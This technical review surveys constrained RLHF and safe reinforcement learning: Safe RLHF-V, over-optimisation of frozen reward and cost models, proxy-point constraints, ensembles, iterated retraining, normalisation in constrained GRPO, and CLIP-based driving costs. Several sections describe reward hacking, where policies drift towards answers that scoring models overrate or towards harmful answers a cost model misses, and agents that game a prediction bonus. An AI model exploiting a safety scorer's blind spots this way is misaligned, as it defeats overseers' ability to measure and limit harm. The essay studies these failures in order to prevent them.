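Safe RLHF-V tested three image-and-text models on five sets of prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. In all 15 combinations, the trained model beat the starting model on both safety and helpfulness, with win rates of 53–85% for safety and 58–87% for helpfulness. Training on safety preferences alone sometimes produced much safer models. For one model on the paper's own prompts, it won 96% of the safety comparisons, against 58% for Safe RLHF-V, so the constraint balanced safety and helpfulness rather than maximizing safety.

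Ji and colleagues also repeated the comparison between fixed and adaptive weights on one of the models, Qwen2-VL-7B, this time varying the starting value of λ. When λ was fixed, the results depended strongly on its value, and at the extremes the model produced gibberish. When λ could adapt, both win rates ended near 70% whatever the starting value. This supports a more modest but more useful claim than the one in the original Safe RLHF paper, that an adaptive λ saves the designer from having to find the best fixed weight, even though it may not outperform it.

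## Constrained RLHF and over-optimisation of a frozen scoring model

Safe RLHF froze its reward and cost models within each of its three rounds, and the risk of reward hacking limited how long a round could run. The general problem is over-optimisation, in which a policy trained against a frozen scoring model usually improves at first in both score and true quality. Later the score keeps rising while true quality falls, because the policy is changing in ways that only the scoring model rewards.

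Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout a training run, so most research on over-optimisation uses a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the data, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, the policy trains against the proxy, and the gold model scores the result. As Gao et al. acknowledge, this setup leaves out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they actually want.

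The effect also appears without a gold model. In one experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to compare a PPO policy with the model it started from. The policy won 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps but 46.8% after 158, although the reward model's scores had kept rising. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports the same pattern for PPO on Gemma2-2B, a small open model.

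Part of the cause is that the policy moves away from the data the scoring model was trained on. Dai, Chen and their co-authors sorted a policy's answers by whether they contained any word that was very unlikely given the proxy reward model's training data. For answers without such words, the proxy agreed with the gold model 72–76% of the time about which of two answers was better. For answers with them, agreement fell to 58–62%, and these answers became more common during training.

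### Holding each score at the point where it stops helping

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) uses constraints to address over-optimisation. The method finds each score's proxy point, the value at which the score stops tracking quality, and then trains the policy to reach that value without exceeding it.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a small problem in which GPT-2, an early language model, had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Each line received two scores. The first, METEOR, measures how closely the line matches the real next line in words, synonyms and phrasing. The second comes from a classifier and is 1 if the line has the same intent as the real one, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise. Only the intent score comes from a learned model. As their measure of true quality, they averaged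 six other automatic measures of overlap and diversity. They chose these measures so that over-optimisation would occur, and did not try to reproduce human judgement.

They found the proxy points as follows:

1. They trained GPT-2 with PPO on METEOR alone and on intent alone, five runs each, without a penalty for drifting from the original model.
2. During each run they recorded both scores and the true quality, which rose and then fell.
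3. They fitted a polynomial surface that predicts true quality from the two scores, ignoring regions with little data.
4. They took the highest point on the surface, which was 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

The third step matters because the two scores are correlated, so raising one also changes the other. The best pair of values therefore differs from the two values found separately, and using that pair as the target gave better results.

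The second stage is a CMDP with an unusual reward. The policy earns reward for staying close to the original GPT-2, and the constraints force it to move. In the version called μ-PPO, each score must be at least its proxy point. In ξ-PPO, each score must equal it, so the multiplier can be negative. With one score, the ξ-PPO update uses the advantage

(1 − ξ)A_KL + ξA_S,

where A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the original model, A_S is the advantage for the score, and ξ lies between −1 and 1. While the score is too low, ξ rises and the policy chases the score. If the score overshoots, ξ can fall to, say, −0.2, and the update then actively pushes the score back down.

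Both versions reached higher true quality than PPO with fixed weights, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. The comparison was reasonably fair because PPO's weights were tuned over ten runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO also maintained its quality better when training ran three times as long. A third version, All-PPO, maximised the scores while keeping each below its proxy point, and did worse because its training was unstable.

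The targets had to be fairly exact. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off lower, and setting them 10% too high caused over-optimisation again. To save compute, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusts the targets within a single run, based on repeated checks of true quality. It worked well, but they warn that the range of achievable targets was small, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good one.

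Every variant needs some way to measure true quality. This is a bigger drawback for a cost than for a reward, because a designer who can measure true harm often enough to locate a proxy point can also use those measurements to check directly whether the policy stays within its budget.

### A stable score with changing quality

Two years later, Dai, Chen and colleagues used ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method in a more realistic setting. The policy was Alpaca-7B, the gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the proxies were language models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers located the proxy point in several runs of ordinary PPO and used the most cautious value.

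The constraint held the proxy's score near the target, but the gold score kept changing. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied unpredictably. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy's score alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins.

This is to be expected from a constraint on an average, because many policies have the same average score and some are much better than others. The proxy point comes from runs in which PPO pushed the score up as fast as it could. A constrained run takes a different path and can reach the same score with quite different answers.

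The result does not cleanly refute the original method. Dai, Chen and colleagues used one learned reward model instead of two simple scores, which removes the part of the method that balanced several scores. They also replaced the smooth limit on the multiplier, which reacted too slowly in their shorter runs, with a hard cut-off. The original method was a baseline in their paper, and baselines rarely get as much tuning as the competing method a paper is about. Still, the original method did worse in the larger test, which is closer to how people train language models.

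Dai, Chen and colleagues' own method, BSPO, limits which words the policy produces rather than the scores it reaches. It gives the lowest possible value to any word that is very unlikely given the reward model's training data, so the policy learns to produce text similar to that data. BSPO reached the highest gold score in all three settings. The same approach might protect a cost model, but they leave extending it to several scoring models for future work.

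### Does a constraint put less strain on a frozen model?

One can reasonably argue that over-optimisation should matter less for a cost model than for a reward model. Training always pushes the policy towards higher reward, and so towards answers that the reward model overrates. The pressure to reduce cost eases once the policy meets the budget, because λ falls, and training then does little to favour strange answers with extremely low predicted costs.

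Even when a constraint is met, the policy is still trained to increase the reward, so its behaviour depends on what the reward is. In μ-PPO the reward is closeness to the original model, so when a score reaches its target, the policy drifts back towards familiar text, where the scoring model is most reliable. In Safe RLHF the reward is helpfulness, so training still favours more helpful answers after the predicted cost meets the budget. Some of the most helpful answers to a harmful request are harmful ones that the cost model misses.

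Suppose a policy can give three answers to a request. A harmless answer has a reward of 1 and a predicted cost of 0. A harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a predicted cost of 1. A second harmful answer also has a reward of 3, but the cost model misses the harm and predicts a cost of 0. At λ = 3, the values of r − λĉ are 1, 0 and 3, so the first harmful answer ranks below the harmless one, but the second ranks highest. Raising λ further doesn't lower the second harmful answer's value, because its predicted cost is 0.

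This selection also means that the cost model's original test results no longer describe its performance on the new policy. Suppose 200 of a policy's answers are harmful and the cost model flags 190 of them. Its recall, the share of harmful answers it flags, is 95%. Training then replaces those 190 answers with harmless ones. The model missed all the harmful answers that remain, so its recall on the new policy is zero, even though its parameters haven't changed and its recall on the original test data is still 95%.

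The new policy is much safer than the old one, with 10 harmful answers instead of 200, but the designer can no longer see the ones that remain. If the reward favours violations that the cost model misses and their number grows from 10 to 100, the predicted cost stays the same.

A recall of exactly zero is an extreme case. A budget above zero leaves some harmful answers that the cost model catches, and training against those also discourages similar answers that it misses. If 20 caught answers and 5 missed ones remain after training, recall is 80%. But recall measured on the old policy's answers will usually be higher than recall on the new policy's.

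Searching with a frozen policy can have a similar effect. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system that samples many answers and uses a learned safety filter to decide which are eligible. Some unsafe answers pass the filter, and choosing the eligible answer with the highest reward can amplify these errors. In the example above, 810 answers pass the filter and 10 of them, or 1.2%, are harmful. If harmful answers always get higher rewards than harmless ones, picking the best of 10 accepted answers gives a harmful one 12% of the time, rising to 71% with 100 accepted answers.

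Some missed violations are harmless, though. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that scoring errors have a negligible effect on policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, if they occur on outputs that are sufficiently improbable at the start. This is because an output's influence on the update is proportional to its probability. A frozen cost model can therefore miss some violations without the policy learning to exploit them.

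The guarantee applies only to a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, and the initial probability it requires shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. It also assumes a fixed reward, without a multiplier that changes during training. A violation that makes up 1% of the starting policy's answers is probably too common for the guarantee to help.

Shang and colleagues also found that scoring an output too low is usually harmless if its score is below the policy's initial average, unless it was one of the best outputs available. For a cost model, this suggests that missed violations matter more than false alarms. A false alarm makes the policy avoid a harmless answer and lose some reward, but a missed violation can lead the policy to produce that violation more often. A test of the cost model should therefore give most weight to missed violations that earn a high reward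 and that the starting policy already produces occasionally.

### Using several models at once

One remedy is to train several scoring models and use the lowest score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. They also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

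When the system picked the best of many sampled answers, both pessimistic methods prevented over-optimisation. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy, because one model that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average. With PPO, the pessimistic methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

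Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models. For a cost, the pessimistic choice is the highest of the five predictions, which helps more when the models make different mistakes. If each model independently misses 5% of violations, all five miss the same violation about three times in ten million. If they all miss the same 5%, the ensemble is no better than a single model. Models trained on identical data are likely to share most of their mistakes on unfamiliar answers, and Dai, Chen and colleagues give this as the reason over-optimisation still occurred with ensembles in their experiments.

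Pessimism also produces more false alarms, which use up the budget. If each of the five models independently flags 5% of harmless answers, 23% of harmless answers are flagged by at least one model.

### Retraining between rounds

The more direct remedy is to retrain the scoring model between rounds, as Safe RLHF did. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this for reward models over four rounds, with a small language model as the policy, a smaller one as the reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the annotator. Each round added preference labels for answers to 1,000 prompts.

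Retraining greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, policies that drifted far from their starting point collapsed to gold scores below zero, but by the fourth round, policies that had drifted equally far kept positive scores. The gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and every design still showed a little over-optimisation after four.

Design details made a large difference. Training each new reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well when the models were small, but came close when they were larger. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's result over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, partly because their answers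 had become less varied.

The finding about pooled data should carry over to cost models, and probably matters more there, because a policy produces fewer violations for a cost model to learn from as it gets safer, while an improving policy still produces good and bad answers for a reward model to compare. In the example with 1,000 answers, 200 were harmful before training and 10 afterwards, so collecting 200 new harmful answers by random sampling would mean labelling 20,000 answers.

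In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained policies based on the language models Llama and Phi to design signal-processing programs for heart recordings. The programs had to meet limits on delay, processor cycles and memory, and a separate checker predicted whether each design did. After training, most groups of candidate designs contained no violations. The researchers then retrained the checker on the new designs, without the old data, and tested it on the old policy's designs. The figures give the probability that the checker ranks a random permitted design above a random violation, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

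| Data for retraining the checker | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New designs, labels for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New designs, labels for the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| New and old designs, labels for the limits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

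Labels for overall success did the most damage because they trained the checker on the rest of the task as well as the limits. Task information got into the cost model, which is the counterpart of reward contamination. But even correct labels badly damaged one of the four checkers when the new designs contained too few violations. Adding an equal number of old designs prevented the damage in every case.

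The limits in this experiment are exact and easy to compute, the checkers are tiny compared with a language model, and Cieślak and Łubiński did not use the retrained checkers in further policy training. But the mechanism is general, since a model can't learn to recognise violations that its data no longer contain.

Other findings from iterated RLHF are less certain to transfer. Restarting the policy seems sensible for costs too, since a policy that has converged on violations the cost model misses may be hard to correct. But restarting also brings back the old violations, and the multiplier must adjust to them again. These experiments had no multiplier, so they did not test this. The levelling-off after three rounds may depend on how many violations each round finds, so it could differ for a team that searches for them deliberately.

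Calibration is the largest untested question. Wolf and colleagues standardised the scores before measuring how far each reward model was from the gold model, so models that would rank policies in the same order counted as equal. Standardising is reasonable for rewards, but it removes the level and scale that a cost budget depends on. A retrained cost model could rank answers better and still change how much harm the old budget permits, so the designer would have to reset the budget after each round of retraining, using a fixed set of cases with known harm.

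## Constrained GRPO and how normalisation mixes reward with cost

Even a well-calibrated cost model gives poor control if the optimiser changes the weight on its scores. This can happen in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO for training language models, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO's critic is often as large as the policy itself, and GRPO does without one. Instead, it samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, and compares each output with the rest of the group. If r_i is the score of output i, its advantage is

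A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

This calculation is called standardising. Four outputs with scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, and the policy update then works as in PPO.

### Combining reward and cost before or after standardising

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added a cost constraint to GRPO and compared two ways of bringing in the cost. The obvious way is to compute a combined score S_i = R_i − λC_i for each output and standardise that:

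A_i = (S_i − mean of S) / σ_S,

where σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined scores in the group. The alternative, which they call Constrained GRPO with scalarised advantages, standardises reward and cost separately and combines them afterwards:

A_i = Z_R,i − λZ_C,i,

where Z_R,i and Z_C,i are the standardised reward and cost of output i.

The two are easier to compare after rewriting the first formula in terms of the same standardised values:

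A_i = (σ_R/σ_S) Z_R,i − (λσ_C/σ_S) Z_C,i.

When reward and cost are combined before normalisation, the effective weight on cost is λσ_C/σ_S instead of λ, and the effective weight on reward is σ_R/σ_S instead of 1. Both weights depend on λ through σ_S.

Suppose four outputs have rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 and costs of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Then σ_R is 0.5 and σ_C is about 0.43. At λ = 1 the combined scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and σ_S is also about 0.43. At λ = 4 they are −3, 0, 1 and 0, and σ_S is 1.5.

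| | Combined first, λ = 1 | Combined first, λ = 4 | Separate, λ = 1 | Separate, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective weight on reward | 1.15 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective weight on cost | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1 | 4 |
| Advantage: reward 1, cost 1 | −0.58 | −1.67 | −0.73 | −5.93 |
| Advantage: reward 1, cost 0 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 3.31 |
| Advantage: reward 0, cost 0 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.42 | 1.31 |

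When reward and cost are combined before standardisation, quadrupling λ barely raises the weight on cost. It mainly lowers the weight on reward. The outputs in the last two rows of the table are equally harmless, so raising λ should not change the gap between them. But the gap falls from 2.31 to 0.67 when reward and cost are combined first, and stays at 2 when they are standardised separately.

Girgis and colleagues prove a general version of this by calculating how the policy update responds to a small change in a multiplier, for a fixed group of outputs. With combined scores, raising the multiplier strengthens the push away from costly outputs, as intended, but it also changes σ_S, which rescales the whole update, including the part due to reward. The size of this rescaling depends on the covariance between the cost and the combined score. Standardising reward and cost separately removes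 it.

Reward and cost still compete to some extent in Constrained GRPO, because it also normalises the multipliers. The weights on the reward and on all the costs are positive and add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

### Why the damage appears across prompts

Dividing by σ_S scales reward and cost equally within a group, so when λ quadruples in the example, the cost's weight relative to the reward's still quadruples too, from 0.87 to 3.46. If every group had the same σ_S, dividing by it would only make the update smaller, much like OmniSafe's division by 1 + λ.

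σ_S differs between prompts. Suppose a second prompt in the batch has outputs with the same rewards but no cost. Its σ_S is 0.5 whatever λ is, so the weight on reward stays at 1. Raising λ from 1 to 4 then cuts the weight on reward to 0.33 for the prompt where the policy is sometimes harmful and leaves it unchanged for the other. This is reward contamination, because the cost changes how much the policy learns from reward on one prompt relative to another.

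Normalisation also limits how much the multiplier can increase the weight on cost. As λ grows, σ_S grows almost in proportion to λσ_C, so the effective weight on cost levels off near 1. If costs vary on only a few prompts, the reward signal from the other prompts can outweigh the cost signal however large λ becomes. Normalising the multipliers doesn't help, because when all the costs on a prompt are equal, multiplying the reward by 0.01 doesn't change its standardised value.

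*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrated this cancellation with a prediction bonus rather than a safety cost, but the arithmetic is the same. Language-model agents did simulated household tasks and received a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was almost the only thing that differed between attempts, so standardising scaled it up to full size. With bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, success rates all ended at 1% or less, as the agents learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of training without the bonus.

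### What separate standardising changes

Standardising reward and cost separately also distorts the balance between them, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. At λ = 4, a unit of cost should count four times as much as a unit of reward. Combining the two signals before standardising keeps that ratio within each group, but standardising them separately divides each by its own spread, which changes the ratio to about 4.6 in the example.

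Standardising costs within each group penalises a rare violation much more than a common one. In a group of 16 outputs with one violation, the standardised cost of that violation is about 3.9. If half the outputs are violations, it is 1. Standardising also removes differences in severity between groups, since costs of 10, 0, 0 and 0 have the same standardised values as costs of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The multiplier update still uses the original costs, so training can settle at the budget, but the resulting policy may not have the highest reward possible within that budget.

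Subtracting the group means without dividing by any standard deviation would keep the intended weights. This worked for Wang, but Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that it failed when they trained a small model to call software tools with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO, but none of the outputs had the right format. Their weights were fixed, whereas an adaptive multiplier would keep rising while the format was wrong, so the option is worth testing in constrained training. Girgis and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

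Standardising each term separately came from work on combining several rewards with fixed weights. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that GRPO on a sum of rewards mostly follows the reward with the largest variance. They trained a language model to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability reward varied more. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output in English scored 0.99 for readability. Standardising each reward separately prevented this.

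GDPO also standardises each reward within the group and adds the results, but then normalises the sum over the whole batch. This step divides by the same number for every prompt, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between prompts. On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

Liu and colleagues also found that fixed weights can be a poor way to set priorities. When they trained a model to give correct but short answers to mathematics problems, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers were too long, because the length target was easy to meet. This supports using constraints, because a multiplier keeps changing until the measured behaviour reaches its target.

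*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a simpler baseline. It attributes this to giving every signal an equal spread, which diluted the one for correct answers. The evidence is weak, since one of the runs was unstable and another ran out of memory. But the concern is reasonable, because dividing by the spread makes a minor signal as large as the main one unless the weights are set to offset this.

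### Gridworld, driving and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two versions in a 10 × 10 gridworld where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. Lava covered a fifth of the tiles, and each kind of violation had a limit of 1%. Over five seeds, combining first drove both violation rates to almost zero early in training and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. Standardising separately made learning more stable and let the rates rise towards the limit, which left the agent freer to reach the goal.

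They also ran the gridworld with fixed weights. With combined scores, a weight of only 0.01 on lava nearly eliminated contact with it. Wang's result may explain this. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, so early in training many groups probably contain no successes. The attempts in those groups then differ mainly in lava contact, and standardising gives that difference full weight whatever its coefficient.

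The driving experiment used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that planned the next four seconds of driving. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar aims. Three constraints required the car to avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each 99% of the time. The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1.

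| Method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stays on drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

With combined scores, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1 during training and the weight on reward fell almost to zero, but the car still left the drivable area too often and its progress score kept rising. This is expected if standardising cancels the small weight on reward wherever the group's outputs have equal costs. When reward and cost were standardised separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps.

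The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is closer. PPO-Lagrangian scored higher on the synthetic scenes, which start the car in a bad position, and avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6% of real scenes, compared with 95.7% for Constrained GRPO with separate standardising. But it needed a second 3-billion-parameter network as its critic. No method met all three 99% targets on these test scenes, which are harder than the training ones.

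The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers, the right format and whole-number results. The target for correctness was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Target | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Combined first | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
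| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Standardising the scores separately worked better than combining them first at every model size. The gap was widest for the largest model, which got many more answers wrong when the scores were combined first and averaged 120 tokens per answer, compared with 257 under separate standardising. Girgis and colleagues report that the policies met their targets on the training problems, but all of them missed the correctness target on the test problems. The 3-billion-parameter model with separate standardising missed it by about 10 points. A constraint controls the average on the training prompts, and even an exact cost doesn't guarantee the same average on other prompts.

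### Using a learned cost

All the costs in these experiments are programmed indicators, equal to 1 when a rule detects a violation and 0 otherwise. The same arithmetic applies to a frozen learned cost model, because GRPO uses only the cost values. Even with the cost model frozen, the effective weights can drift during training because the spread of scores in a group changes as the policy changes.

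*SafeDojo* standardises learned costs separately from reward. Before training a policy for a robot arm, it trains a small network to predict the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step, using 1,500 labelled simulated trajectories per task family. The cost of a trajectory is the average predicted probability over its 16 riskiest steps. The trained robot completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, against 45.00% for the best competing method. With obstacles in new positions, the lead almost disappeared, at 49.62% against 49.50%.

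The multiplier λ seems to have adapted little. Policy training took only 20 to 100 updates, and on one task the rate of safe success was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2, and 26% when it started at 0.6. At the selected checkpoint for that task, the average predicted cost was 0.101 against a budget of 0.2, a gap that lowers λ by only about 0.005 per update.

Standardising reward and cost separately protects the policy update from some errors in a learned cost. Ichihara and colleagues show that multiplying a signal by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change which outputs the method favours. For example, if the cost model adds the same error to its score for every answer about burglary, GRPO removes that error when it subtracts the group mean. But the multiplier update compares the original scores with the budget, so miscalibration still changes how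 much harm the budget permits.

### When every output has the same cost

If all the outputs in a group have the same cost, each cost equals the group mean and the cost advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The cost term therefore adds nothing to the policy update, whether the outputs are all harmless or all equally harmful. Only reward distinguishes the outputs, so in a harmful group the policy learns to produce the most rewarding harmful output. The harmful group still raises the average cost, and therefore λ, but λ multiplies a cost advantage of zero in that group.

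This is common in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful requests and found that half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. If each response is safe with probability p, the chance that a group of G contains both safe and unsafe responses is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If each response is harmful with probability p, a group of eight contains both safe and harmful responses 99% of the time when p is 0.5, but only 8% of the time when p is 0.99 or 0.01. When all eight are safe or all eight are harmful, the cost advantage is zero. A critic wouldn't fully solve this problem, since a critic that correctly predicts that every response will be harmful also gives a cost advantage of zero. Chen and colleagues instead train the model directly on a safe reference response to each harmful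 request, so it can learn from a safe response even when it never produces one itself.

A learned cost model adds a further problem, because its scores are rarely exactly equal. Suppose it gives four harmless outputs costs of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. Standardising these costs separately from the rewards gives the same values as standardising 0, 0, 0 and 1, so an output with a meaningless extra 0.01 gets the full penalty for a violation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO in general, that dividing by a small spread makes the update noisier. Combining reward and cost before standardising avoids the problem when rewards vary, because a cost difference of 0.01 is small compared with the differences in reward. If the two are standardised separately, the constant in the denominator can help only if it is large compared with the noise in the cost model's scores.

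## A frozen vision–language model as a safety signal for driving

The cost models described so far learned from labelled examples of harm. A designer without labels can write the rule in words and use a pretrained model that already relates words to situations. Researchers call this zero-shot prediction because the model gets no examples of the task. The model normally stays frozen, since there are no labels to retrain it on.

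### Turning a written rule into a cost

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, tried this on agents that cross a small grid world or steer a simulated robot while avoiding one kind of hazard, such as lava. The rule changes from episode to episode, and people can phrase it freely. The method predicts a cost at each step as follows:

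1. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, condenses the rule to what the agent must avoid.
2. A set of templates turns the agent's current observation and action into a sentence.
3. A smaller language model, the encoder, converts the condensed rule and the sentence into two vectors. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
4. The predicted cost is 1 if the cosine similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

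PPO-Lagrangian uses the predicted costs to train the cost critic and update λ, but not in the reward. Lou and colleagues first fine-tuned the encoder on pairs of rules labelled by whether both forbid the same thing, so the method isn't purely zero-shot, but it never uses the true cost.

Fine-tuning raised the predictor's recall from 86.6% to 98.0%, and its precision, the share of flagged steps that are real violations, from 87.4% to 89.8%. For every 100 real violations, the fine-tuned predictor therefore flags about 109 steps, 98 correctly and 11 falsely, so a budget on predicted costs is slightly stricter than the same budget on real violations. Without fine-tuning, the predictor flags about 99 steps, which is close to the real total only because about 13 missed violations and 12 false alarms nearly cancel. Its total is more accurate, but it misses more violations, which the policy could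 exploit.

Policies trained on the predicted costs were about as safe as those trained on the true costs, and on some tasks safer. Lou and colleagues suggest that the predictor sometimes flagged risky but permitted moves, which made the policy more cautious. When the rule was not condensed first, violations rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode in a layout where a winding safe path runs through lava.

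The templates probably made the task much easier than it would be outside a simulator. They described the agent's situation in words, so the language models only had to classify whether two short texts were about the same thing, whereas a car would need to generate that description from camera images.

### Scoring video frames with CLIP

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes VLM-Safe-RL, a system that uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give similar vectors to a picture and a text that describes it. While the policy trains, a frozen CLIP model compares rendered frames of the simulation with four descriptions of good driving, such as "the car is navigating traffic safely with proper spacing", and four of bad driving, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The policy never receives the images and drives from a list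 of numbers that describes its surroundings.

Let u₊ be the frame's average cosine similarity to the good descriptions and u₋ its average similarity to the bad ones. Rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 gives the two scores:

r_CLIP = (u₊ + 1)/2 and c_CLIP = (u₋ + 1)/2.

The good-driving score goes into the reward. At each step the policy trains on

r + 0.1 κ r_CLIP,

where r is the simulator's reward and κ is a "confidence gate" between 0 and 1:

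κ = |2σ(s(m − m₀)) − 1|, with m = u₊ − u₋.

The gate is near 0 when the margin m is close to the centre m₀, and near 1 when m is far from it in either direction. In the main runs, s is 100 and m₀ is 0.

The bad-driving score goes into the update for λ. After each epoch, a batch of 20,000 steps, the program computes

g = (J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ),

where J_C comes from the simulator's cost, the budget d is 25, c̄ is the average of c_CLIP over the epoch, η₂ is 0.01 and τ is 0.5. In the update for λ, g takes the place of J_C − d. The cost critic still learns only from the simulator's own cost, which is zero until the car hits something or breaks another rule.

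The output that enters the reward is a safety score, so the reward is contaminated by design. The score's descriptions mention proper spacing and the absence of collisions, and the bad-driving similarity also enters the reward through the margin that sets κ. The bonus has a fixed weight of 0.1, so λ can't adjust it when the car becomes more or less dangerous.

### Better on the hardest roads, worse on the easiest

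Tetteh and Fleming compared VLM-Safe-RL with PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, using three settings with progressively larger maps and denser traffic. They also used Bullet Safety-Gym, where a small car has to reach a goal among hazards. They counted an episode as catastrophic if its cost was more than four times the budget.

| Setting | Runs per method | Catastrophic, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophic, with CLIP | Difference in points (95% interval) |
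|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to +1.9) |

The improvement on Hard appeared in nine of the ten pairs of runs with matching random seeds. The deterioration on Easy appeared in all three pairs, but three runs per method are too few for an exact test to reach the usual level of significance. Tetteh and Fleming did not find the cause of the deterioration.

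A second set of CLIP runs makes the result on Hard look less certain. Tetteh and Fleming meant to test a different gate, but the change never took effect, so these runs repeated the original experiment. The five repeat runs on Hard had a catastrophic rate of 27.6%. Pooling all fifteen CLIP runs gives about 22%, which is still below the 31.6% without CLIP, but by 9 to 10 points instead of 12. On Easy, the pooled rate is 28%, still twice the rate without CLIP.

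Neither method came close to meeting the constraint. Average cost on Hard was 149.8 without CLIP and 105.1 with it, against a budget of 25. Training cost alone gave no reason to expect this improvement, since its average at the end of training was slightly higher with CLIP (43.8) than without it (40.9). Training used random traffic and sampled actions from the policy, while the evaluation used fixed traffic and chose actions deterministically.

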